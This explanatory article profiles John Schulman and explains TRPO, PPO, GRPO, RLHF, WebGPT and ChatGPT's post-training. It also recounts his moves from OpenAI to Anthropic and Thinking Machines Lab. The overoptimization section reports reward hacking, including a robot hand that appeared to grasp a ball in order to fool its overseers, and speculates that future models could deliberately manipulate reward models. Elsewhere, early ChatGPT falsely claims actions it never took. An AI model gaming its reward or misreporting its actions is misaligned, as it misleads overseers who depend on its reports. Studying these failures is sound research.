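# John Schulman: from OpenAI to Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab

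## Who is John Schulman, and what problem did TRPO and PPO solve?

John Schulman is an American AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI and is the lead author of two widely used algorithms for training AI systems by trial and error: trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). He worked at OpenAI from December 2015 to August 2024, then at its rival Anthropic until February 2025, when he joined Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines Lab, where he is chief scientist.

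Schulman first studied physics, at Caltech, but a couple of summer research projects didn't excite him, he told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in April 2023. He went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience. His last laboratory rotation was with Pieter Abbeel, whose group worked on helicopter control and towel-folding robots. Schulman spent so much time on the rotation that he asked to change departments. One of his early projects was getting a two-armed robot, the PR2, to tie knots, with surgical stitching in mind. After a few such projects, he began to doubt the methods because every demonstration needed so much engineering of its own. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on a lot of data, had just produced good results in computer vision. He wondered how to bring it to robots, and "the conclusion I came to was reinforcement learning."

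Schulman had not yet finished his doctorate when OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December of that year as a non-profit research company. He was a founding member, Abbeel was an adviser, and donors had pledged $1 billion. Schulman told Manke he was drawn to OpenAI because it was already thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Discussing AGI seemed crazy in 2015, and he wanted to be somewhere he could do it.

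### Why the size of a step matters

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, by making actions that earn reward more likely. In Schulman's work, the policy is a neural network. For a simulated walking robot, the situation is the position and speed of every joint, and the actions are torques. The network isn't given the correct torques and learns from a reward based mostly on forward speed.

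Rewards often come late, which makes it hard to know which action to credit. A robot that falls at step 200 may have gone wrong at step 150. Policy gradient methods, the family to which TRPO and PPO belong, deal with this through the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. In symbols, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here V(s) is the total reward the policy can expect from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a. The policy gradient is then a direction in which to change the network's weights:

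g = E[ Σ A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a. A small step along g raises the probability of better-than-average actions and lowers that of worse ones.

The formula gives the direction of each update but not its size. As OpenAI put it in its post introducing PPO, progress is hopelessly slow if the steps are too small, and performance can collapse if they are too large. Large steps are risky partly because the advantages describe the old policy and become less reliable as the network moves away from it. In addition, an RL policy collects its own training data, so a bad step can do lasting harm, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where the data stay the same. If one oversized update makes a half-trained walking robot topple immediately, the next batch of data will consist of toppling and contain very little from which to relearn walking.

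### Trust region policy optimization

TRPO was Schulman's first answer, written at Berkeley. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from an exact identity: a new policy's performance equals the old policy's performance plus the old policy's advantages, averaged over the actions the new policy would take and the situations it would meet. Nobody knows those situations before running the new policy, so the paper uses the situations the old policy met instead. This gives a surrogate objective, L, that can be computed from data already in hand. At the old policy, L has the same value and slope as true performance, so a small enough policy change that improves L also improves true performance.

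How small is small enough? Their main theorem bounds the error using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

true performance of new policy ≥ L(new) − C × (largest KL divergence in any situation)

An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side at each round can never make the policy worse. But the penalty is multiplied by a constant, C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest advantage in absolute size and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the value in the paper's experiments, C is 39,600 times A_max, and a penalty that large allows only tiny steps.

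The practical algorithm therefore departs from the theorem. It replaces the penalty with a hard limit, the "trust region", and it limits the average KL divergence instead of the largest:

maximize E[ (π_new / π_old) × A ], subject to average KL(π_old, π_new) ≤ δ

Weighting actions sampled from the old policy by the ratio of probabilities lets them represent actions sampled from the new one. In the robot experiments, δ was 0.01. With these changes the guarantee no longer holds, and "Trust Region Policy Optimization" claims only that the working version "tends to give monotonic improvement".

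For each update, TRPO computes a gradient and approximates the KL limit by its curvature, a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the network. This matrix is far too big to store for a large network, so TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which finds the step through repeated matrix-vector products without writing the matrix down. It then shortens the step until the objective improves and the KL limit holds. About ten products per update sufficed, but each takes roughly as much computation as a gradient, so a naive version would spend over 90% of its computation on them. Schulman and colleagues reduced this to about the computation of one extra gradient by using only a tenth of the data for the products. Running time was therefore a smaller problem than TRPO's complicated implementation and its incompatibility with some common network designs, such as those that share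 weights between the policy and the estimate of V.

In simulation, TRPO trained a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker to move forward. An older method that used a fixed penalty in place of the KL limit never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with a single run on each. One version of TRPO scored 10.8 on Breakout, compared with 168 for an earlier method, deep Q-learning, but scored 534.6 on Enduro, compared with 470 for deep Q-learning.

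All this assumes good estimates of the advantage. A few months later, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) addressed how to get them. One method adds up the rewards that followed an action, which is right on average but very noisy. Another looks one step ahead and uses a learned value function, a network that estimates V, for the rest. This is much less noisy but systematically wrong whenever the network is. Generalized advantage estimation blends the two using a parameter, λ, that runs from 0 (rely on the network) to 1 (rely on the rewards). Values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. Combined with TRPO, the method taught a simulated 3D biped a stable running gait from the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience.

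### Proximal policy optimization

By 2017 Schulman was at OpenAI and wanted a method that was as reliable as TRPO but used ordinary gradient steps. The plain policy gradient takes one step per batch of data, then discards the batch. Taking many steps on the same batch would make far better use of the data, but it often led to destructively large updates. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) changed the objective so that the algorithm could take several steps on each batch.

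Let r be the probability of an action under the current network divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Before any training on the batch, r = 1 for every action. PPO maximizes

E[ min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

The clip function leaves r unchanged when it is inside the range and otherwise sets it to the nearer end of the range. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

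Say the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.2 and the network now gives it 0.3, so that r = 1.5. If the advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.5, the clipped term is 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. Raising r to 1.6 would still yield 1.2, so the gradient from this action is zero and training stops pushing. Now let the advantage be −1. The action was a bad one, and updates driven by other samples have made it more likely anyway. The two terms are −1.5 and −1.2, the minimum is −1.5, and the gradient keeps its full force to bring the probability back down. Ratios below the range work the same way in mirror image:

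| r | A | rA | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Stops raising the probability |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Still lowers it |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Stops lowering the probability |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Still raises it |

The rest of PPO is a simple loop. In the robot tests, the policy ran for 2,048 steps, generalized advantage estimation scored the actions, and the network trained on that batch ten times before a new one was collected. PPO needs no matrix or search for a step length, and implementing it means changing a few lines of existing policy gradient code.

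Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with other variants of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, running each variant three times per task for a million steps. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 when set at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, though it was negative only because of one task, a running creature called HalfCheetah. PPO also outperformed other algorithms, including TRPO, on almost all seven tasks.

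The results on Atari were closer. PPO was tested on 49 games against A2C, a standard policy gradient method, and ACER, a much more complicated one that stores and reuses old experience. By average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, which better reflects final performance, ACER won 28 and PPO 19. The case for PPO was that it learned faster than ACER and came close to its final performance with a far simpler algorithm.

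### How much of this was the clipping?

Less than the 2017 paper suggested. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, went through OpenAI's published code and found nine additions that the PPO paper mentioned barely or not at all, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. The code rescaled rewards, for instance, normalized the robot's observations, started the networks from specially chosen weights and sometimes lowered the learning rate as training went on. None of these belongs to PPO in particular. So they tested each algorithm with and without such additions, training at least 80 agents for each average, and added a PPO with the clipping taken out:

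| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO, without additions | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO, without additions | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO, with additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO without clipping, with additions | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

Most of PPO's lead over TRPO on Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid came from additions in the code around the algorithm. Without these additions, PPO and TRPO score about the same on Walker2d. With them, TRPO comes close to PPO on Hopper and easily beats it on Humanoid. On Hopper, switching algorithms changes the score by at most 99 points, while the additions raise it by around 400.

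The evidence on clipping itself is less clear. Engstrom and colleagues saw little difference between PPO with and without it. That is fair for Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d the unclipped version scored more than 400 points lower, well outside the margin of error. The unclipped version also did badly in the 2017 comparison, scoring −0.39, and the training settings are a likely reason for the different results. The 2017 comparison held the learning rate fixed for every variant, whereas the 2020 team tuned it for each, and on all three tasks the unclipped version ended up with a rate at most a fifth of standard PPO's. An algorithm without clipping can apparently do well if something else keeps its steps small, so Schulman's original diagnosis still holds, and clipping is one of several ways to address the problem.

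Clipping does not strictly enforce a trust region either. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of each round, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping and can overshoot. In the 2020 experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the 1 + ε limit, although the average KL divergence stayed low. Later work supports the wider point about code. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Huang and colleagues' list of 37 implementation details needed to reproduce PPO's Atari results.

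### What came after PPO

PPO later became the usual algorithm for RL on language models, including in the work that led to ChatGPT. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The learned value function becomes a burden because it is typically another large network to train and hold in memory.

In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and their colleagues published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without PPO's value network. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its best-known use. For each question, the model writes 16 answers and a rule scores them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about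 −0.6. The advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, along with a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. Trained this way, with no human-written solutions to imitate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

DeepSeek's formula keeps the clip but makes it much weaker. For the first RL stage of the full R1 model, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which caps r at 11 and sets no effective lower limit, since a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. The company found that a tighter limit cut off the gradient for too many tokens. DeepSeek also trained on each batch only once, compared with ten times in the 2017 robot tests, so the policy had less opportunity to move away from the one that produced the data.

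Descendants of this recipe dominate the open systems of 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO "rapidly becoming the standard" for training agents, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses it for the baselines that accompany a small open model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of current practice. It describes a GRPO variant with PPO clipping, in which some processors generate answers while others update the model. This variant omits the KL penalty toward a reference model, as other large open systems now do. None of these papers is evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their strongest models.

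Much of the newer research is about where to clip. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several variants, including GSPO, which computes one ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token, and DAPO, which raises the upper limit to encourage exploration. CISPO caps the weight on each token but keeps its gradient, so no token drops out of training. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO reached the best eventual performance among recent methods. Thinking Machines, Schulman's present company, offers both PPO and CISPO as built-in options in Tinker, its model-training service, and fixes PPO's ε at 0.2, according to its *Tutorial 202*.

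## What did he do to turn language models into ChatGPT?

When OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, Schulman already thought scaling up pre-training was a good idea, but he "wasn't completely sold" on it changing everything, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a May 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He changed his mind because of GPT-3, the far larger model that followed in 2020, and moved his own work and his team's to language.

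GPT-3 was made by pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of web pages and code. A pre-trained model can imitate almost any kind of writing, which makes it awkward to use. It may answer a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions, and early users had to write elaborate prompts with worked examples to get a direct answer. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant with chosen behaviour. Schulman told Patel that it aims for one helpful persona out of the many the model can take on.

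### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A programmer can write a formula that rewards a walking robot for its forward speed, but nobody can write one that rewards a good answer to a question about tax law. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT and later led to ChatGPT.

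The first step was demonstration. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.

Next comes the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this is a cheap way to collect comparisons. A second network then learned to give each answer a score, r, such that

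P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time.

In the third step, the model from step one writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

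Here π is the policy in training, π_start is the model after training on the demonstrations, and β sets the strength of the second term. Averaged over answers, that term is a penalty on the KL divergence between the two. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the answer loses 2.3β of its reward. PPO's clip, by contrast, only discourages large moves away from the policy of the latest round. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explained that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

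Schulman's main contribution to this recipe was PPO, and most of the rest came from other people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made an older idea work with large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, and a network learned a reward from their choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. The researchers trained the robots with Schulman's TRPO algorithm.

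Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to pre-trained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their summarizer mostly copied sentences from the source text, and their labellers liked copying more than the researchers did. Stiennon and colleagues, working under Paul Christiano, trained and monitored their labellers much more closely. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation.

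InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, under Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. Schulman is a co-author of the paper but not one of its primary authors. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias. RLHF also lowered its scores on some standard language benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the RL stage.

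The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model was trained on a fairly noisy signal. That signal also reflected the tastes of a small group. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to any broader idea of human values.

### WebGPT

Schulman himself came to ChatGPT through a different project, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. He was one of its four joint leads. Christiano and Beth Barnes had suggested the project, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, suggested working on factual errors.

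WebGPT browsed the web as plain text. At each step it received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its actions so far, then issued a command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer supported by the quotations. These references were mainly there to help labellers check the answers. Researching a claim about, say, the history of swear words from scratch takes a long time, and different people will reach different conclusions. It is much easier to check whether a quoted page supports the claim.

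The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers, nearly all on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The best model wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest reward model score, a method called best-of-n sampling. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative because they also gave references and followed the same instructions. A perfect imitator would be expected to win about half the time, so the 56% suggests that human feedback improved the answers beyond what imitation could achieve.

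PPO contributed little to this. People preferred the RL-trained model to the one trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time, and they preferred best-of-64 sampling to that same baseline 68% of the time. Combining the two was hardly better than sampling alone, so the team left RL out of its final models. One explanation the team suggested was that RL exploited flaws in the reward model more than sampling did, a problem Schulman would soon study directly. Nakano and colleagues also noted that rewarding a model for convincing a labeller encourages it to pick whichever sources look convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence.

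### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

Schulman told Patel that after WebGPT, it was clear that the next version should be conversational. People want to ask follow-up questions, and their questions sometimes need clarifying before the model can answer. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished pre-training in early 2022. They kept web browsing for a while, then played it down because the model could already answer so much without it. The model was also unexpectedly good at helping with code.

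The chat model was a side project at first. OpenAI's main RL effort was InstructGPT and its successors, because those were the models its customers used. GPT-4 finished pre-training in August 2022, and colleagues then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Schulman says the results were so exciting that people forgot about chat for a time. But that early GPT-4 was unreliable and sometimes gave unhinged answers. The team went back to chat and eventually mixed the chat and instruction datasets, hoping to get the strengths of both.

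Schulman says chat worked better because the task was clearer to labellers. The instruction models had grown out of text completion, and "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" is confusing for both the model and the person writing the example answer. Given half of an angry letter, for example, a labeller might not know whether to finish it, tone it down, or give advice about it. With a chat assistant, people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so their examples were more consistent and the model's personality became more coherent.

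He was also struck by how little data it took to fix some problems. Early versions would falsely claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. The team wrote a small set of examples, "something like 30" as he remembered it, in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things. Adding these to the rest of the training data was enough to fix the problem, and the model also declined other things that the examples didn't cover. This is his recollection, and no published experiment supports it, but it fits his remark elsewhere in the interview that a model fine-tuned only in English also behaves well in Spanish.

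According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), a reposted news story, the team considered limiting the product to helping with meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it broad. Some colleagues wanted to delay its release until GPT-4 was ready.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same method as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, ran PPO against it, and repeated the process several times. Its acknowledgements list more than 80 people, with Schulman first and Barret Zoph second. Manke credits Schulman with leading the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. This is fair, though the base model, the reward-learning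 method and much of the data came from other groups.

Patel asked whether someone outside OpenAI could have made ChatGPT using the company's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman said. He couldn't remember whether GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning, but if it had, he thought an outsider could have come "decently close". Training once on human-written conversations would not have been enough, because some of the answers people write are beyond what the model can produce, and it learns to imitate them badly. OpenAI made a similar point about honesty at the launch, saying that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the human demonstrator knows. Without RL, an outsider would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers. Schulman thought that putting a chat interface on the RL-trained instruction model OpenAI had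 released shortly before would also have come fairly close, though that model was worse at facts and at knowing its limits.

In a later interview, Schulman went further and said that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. This assumes that TeamDay's web summary of the interview, *John Schulman*, quotes him correctly.

### Reward model overoptimization

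In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published a month before ChatGPT came out, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the main weakness of RLHF. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well but aren't good. Researchers had often seen this happen, but measuring it properly would have required an enormous number of human judgements.

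So they replaced the people in the experiment with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and measured how the gold score changed.

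The gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept going up. Simple formulas fit the gold curves well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, a measure of how far optimization has gone. Then

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

RL: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The α term represents the early gain, and the β term represents the damage that eventually overtakes it. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula gives a gold score for each n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.67 when the policy picks the best of 4 answers and 1.15 with 64. It peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it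 up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimization then pushes the policy towards lengths at which this is no longer true, and the proxy continues to reward them. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus random error, and the true score and the error vary equally. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky errors, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true score still keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues think noise explains much of the gap between the proxy's early gains and the real ones, while the failures on unfamiliar answers explain most of β.

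Larger proxies had smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size barely beat chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. OpenAI had put a KL penalty into InstructGPT partly to prevent overoptimization, but in these experiments the penalty gave no better gold score at any given distance from the initial policy and worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

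Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements looks more promising. If the policy covers the same total distance in k stages, with a new reward model for each, the RL formula predicts an extra βd log k of gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances can be added together, which they had not tested. The prediction is still a reason to repeat the whole process, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

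This matters for alignment because real RLHF has no gold score. Developers see the proxy score, which keeps improving after the answers have begun to get worse, and they can detect the decline only by collecting new human judgements. ChatGPT's wordiness was a mild case, which OpenAI blamed on trainers who preferred longer answers and on overoptimization, citing Schulman's paper. The experiment treated its gold model as right by definition, so it could not cover the worse case in which people are fooled, as when a robot hand in an earlier OpenAI project learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Nor could it cover deliberate manipulation of the reward models, because the policies of 2022 were too weak for that. Gao and colleagues thought later systems might be capable of it, and that the curves they had found could then stop holding.

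The pattern has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on human comparisons, so dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy as well as how far the policy has moved, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Their gold standard is again a model, so the gap between what people approve and what they want is still unmeasured.

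### Leading post-training

From 2022 to 2024, Schulman co-led OpenAI's post-training team, which developed the models for ChatGPT and for the company's paying developers, according to the Stanford HAI biography *John Schulman*. In an interview with Schulman, Patel said the current GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points higher than the version OpenAI first released. Elo scores rank models by how often people prefer their answers in head-to-head comparisons, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. When Patel asked whether post-training explained the gain, Schulman said it explained most of it. He attributed the gain to many separate improvements that added up: better data, more of it, further rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use, and changes in what the team asked annotators to record.

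He gave no breakdown, and Elo favors post-training because it measures which answers people prefer, and RLHF trains models to produce those answers. Elo can't distinguish a more capable model from a more agreeable one. Pre-training still used far more of OpenAI's computation in 2024, but Schulman expected the balance to shift, partly because a good model's output was by then arguably better training material than most of the web.

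## Why did he leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and then join Thinking Machines Lab?

In May 2024, the month Patel's interview came out, Schulman took charge of alignment research at OpenAI. He replaced Jan Leike, the head of alignment, who had resigned. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had also resigned. The two had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to keep future, far more capable AI systems under control. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, according to CIO Dive.

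As he left, Leike complained publicly that safety had been losing out at OpenAI for years, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and safety for the next generation of models, and he worried that it wasn't on course to get there. OpenAI then dissolved the superalignment team, saying it would integrate the group more deeply into the rest of its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024).

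On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee and listed Schulman, a member, as Head of Alignment Science (OpenAI, 2024). The other members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and four senior staff. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and would then make recommendations to the full board.

The announcement doesn't describe Schulman's job, but it shows that other people led related work. Aleksander Madry was Head of Preparedness, Lilian Weng was Head of Safety Systems, and Matt Knight ran security. Schulman was responsible for alignment research, apparently in addition to his post-training work, since OpenAI's spokesperson called it an "expanded role". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024) therefore overstates his responsibilities when it says that he oversaw the company's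 AI safety efforts.

### The August 2024 letter

Schulman kept the job for less than three months. In early August, before the committee's 90 days were up, he told his colleagues in a note, which he also posted on X, that he was leaving for Anthropic. He wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and start a new chapter in which he could "return to hands-on technical work". He expected to find new perspectives at Anthropic and to work with people deeply engaged in the topics that interested him most.

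Schulman wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." He said the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" and called his decision personal.

Schulman and Leike seem to contradict each other because they were talking about different things. Leike was complaining about the company's priorities as a whole, including security and monitoring, over several years, while Schulman denied only a lack of support for alignment research, which he had run only since May. Leaders stung by Leike's exit may well have given that research more support over the summer. Neither man said how much of the promised computing power the alignment researchers received, which is the figure that would do most to settle the matter.

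Farewell notes to colleagues rarely contain complaints, so a polite one is weak evidence that all was well. But Schulman could have left out the subject of alignment funding, and he chose to credit the leadership. The most natural reading is that he had no serious quarrel over that funding. The letter doesn't show whether he thought OpenAI was careful enough overall.

Fortune (2024) reported later that month that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, listed Schulman among the departures that had decimated the company's AGI safety staff. The list is a fair count of who had left, but it doesn't show why each person did.

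The wish for hands-on work is easier to check against his career. By then he had spent about two years co-leading a large team, and the new role had added a research programme and a committee seat. Leike was also already at Anthropic, having joined on the day OpenAI announced its committee. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) quotes his plans for a new team there. It would study scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check) and weak-to-strong generalization (whether a strong model can learn good behaviour from a weaker supervisor), and try to automate alignment research.

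### About six months at Anthropic

Little is publicly known about what Schulman worked on at Anthropic. When he left, he thanked "Jared, Jan, Dario, and others", presumably chief science officer Jared Kaplan, Leike and Amodei. The mention of Jan suggests that Schulman worked with Leike's alignment researchers, but he didn't name a team in his message.

He kept working with people at Anthropic after he left. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., October 2025) lists him under Thinking Machines Lab, alongside co-authors from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The models tested included Grok 4, released in July 2025, so much of the work must have been done after his departure.

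The paper is about model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. A specification can ask for two good things that conflict. In one test request, someone about to present to a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The model has to choose between following the instruction and being accurate. To find many such conflicts, the researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They ended up with more than 410,000 requests.

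Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a clear specification should produce similar answers, so wide disagreement may indicate a gap or a contradiction in the text. They checked this using five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification. All five models failed to comply with it on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

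The three judges were AI models, though, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. They disagreed partly because they interpreted the same principle differently, which supports the claim that the wording is ambiguous. Schulman had encountered a similar problem with the labellers for OpenAI's instruction models.

### The move to Mira Murati's start-up

In February 2025, Schulman confirmed on X that he had left Anthropic the week before. Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic* reproduces the message. He said leaving hadn't been easy, because he enjoyed the research environment and the people, but that he had chosen "another opportunity that I found extremely compelling". He promised details in the coming weeks. The message contains no criticism of Anthropic and, unlike his August letter, doesn't mention alignment.

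News of his destination came from Goldman (2025), *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, which relied on two unnamed people who had spoken directly with those involved. Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had left in September 2024, and her company had yet to announce a name or a product. Goldman wrote that it was unclear why Schulman had left so soon or what he would do there. He may have wanted to build something new with former colleagues, among them Barret Zoph, who had worked on ChatGPT with him, but this is a guess. His own statement gives no more explanation than the word "compelling".

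### LoRA Without Regret

As chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, Schulman returned to the technical work he had said he missed. The company's research blog, *Connectionism*, credits him as the lead author of *LoRA Without Regret*, a study published on 29 September 2025. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular use, and the study examines when LoRA, a method that needs less computing power, works as well as full fine-tuning.

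Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which other researchers introduced in 2021, freezes the weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix W, the model uses

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, α is a fixed scaling constant, and r, the rank, is the width of B and the height of A. Only A and B change during training. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, or 128 times fewer. B starts at zero, so adding the two matrices doesn't initially change the model's behavior.

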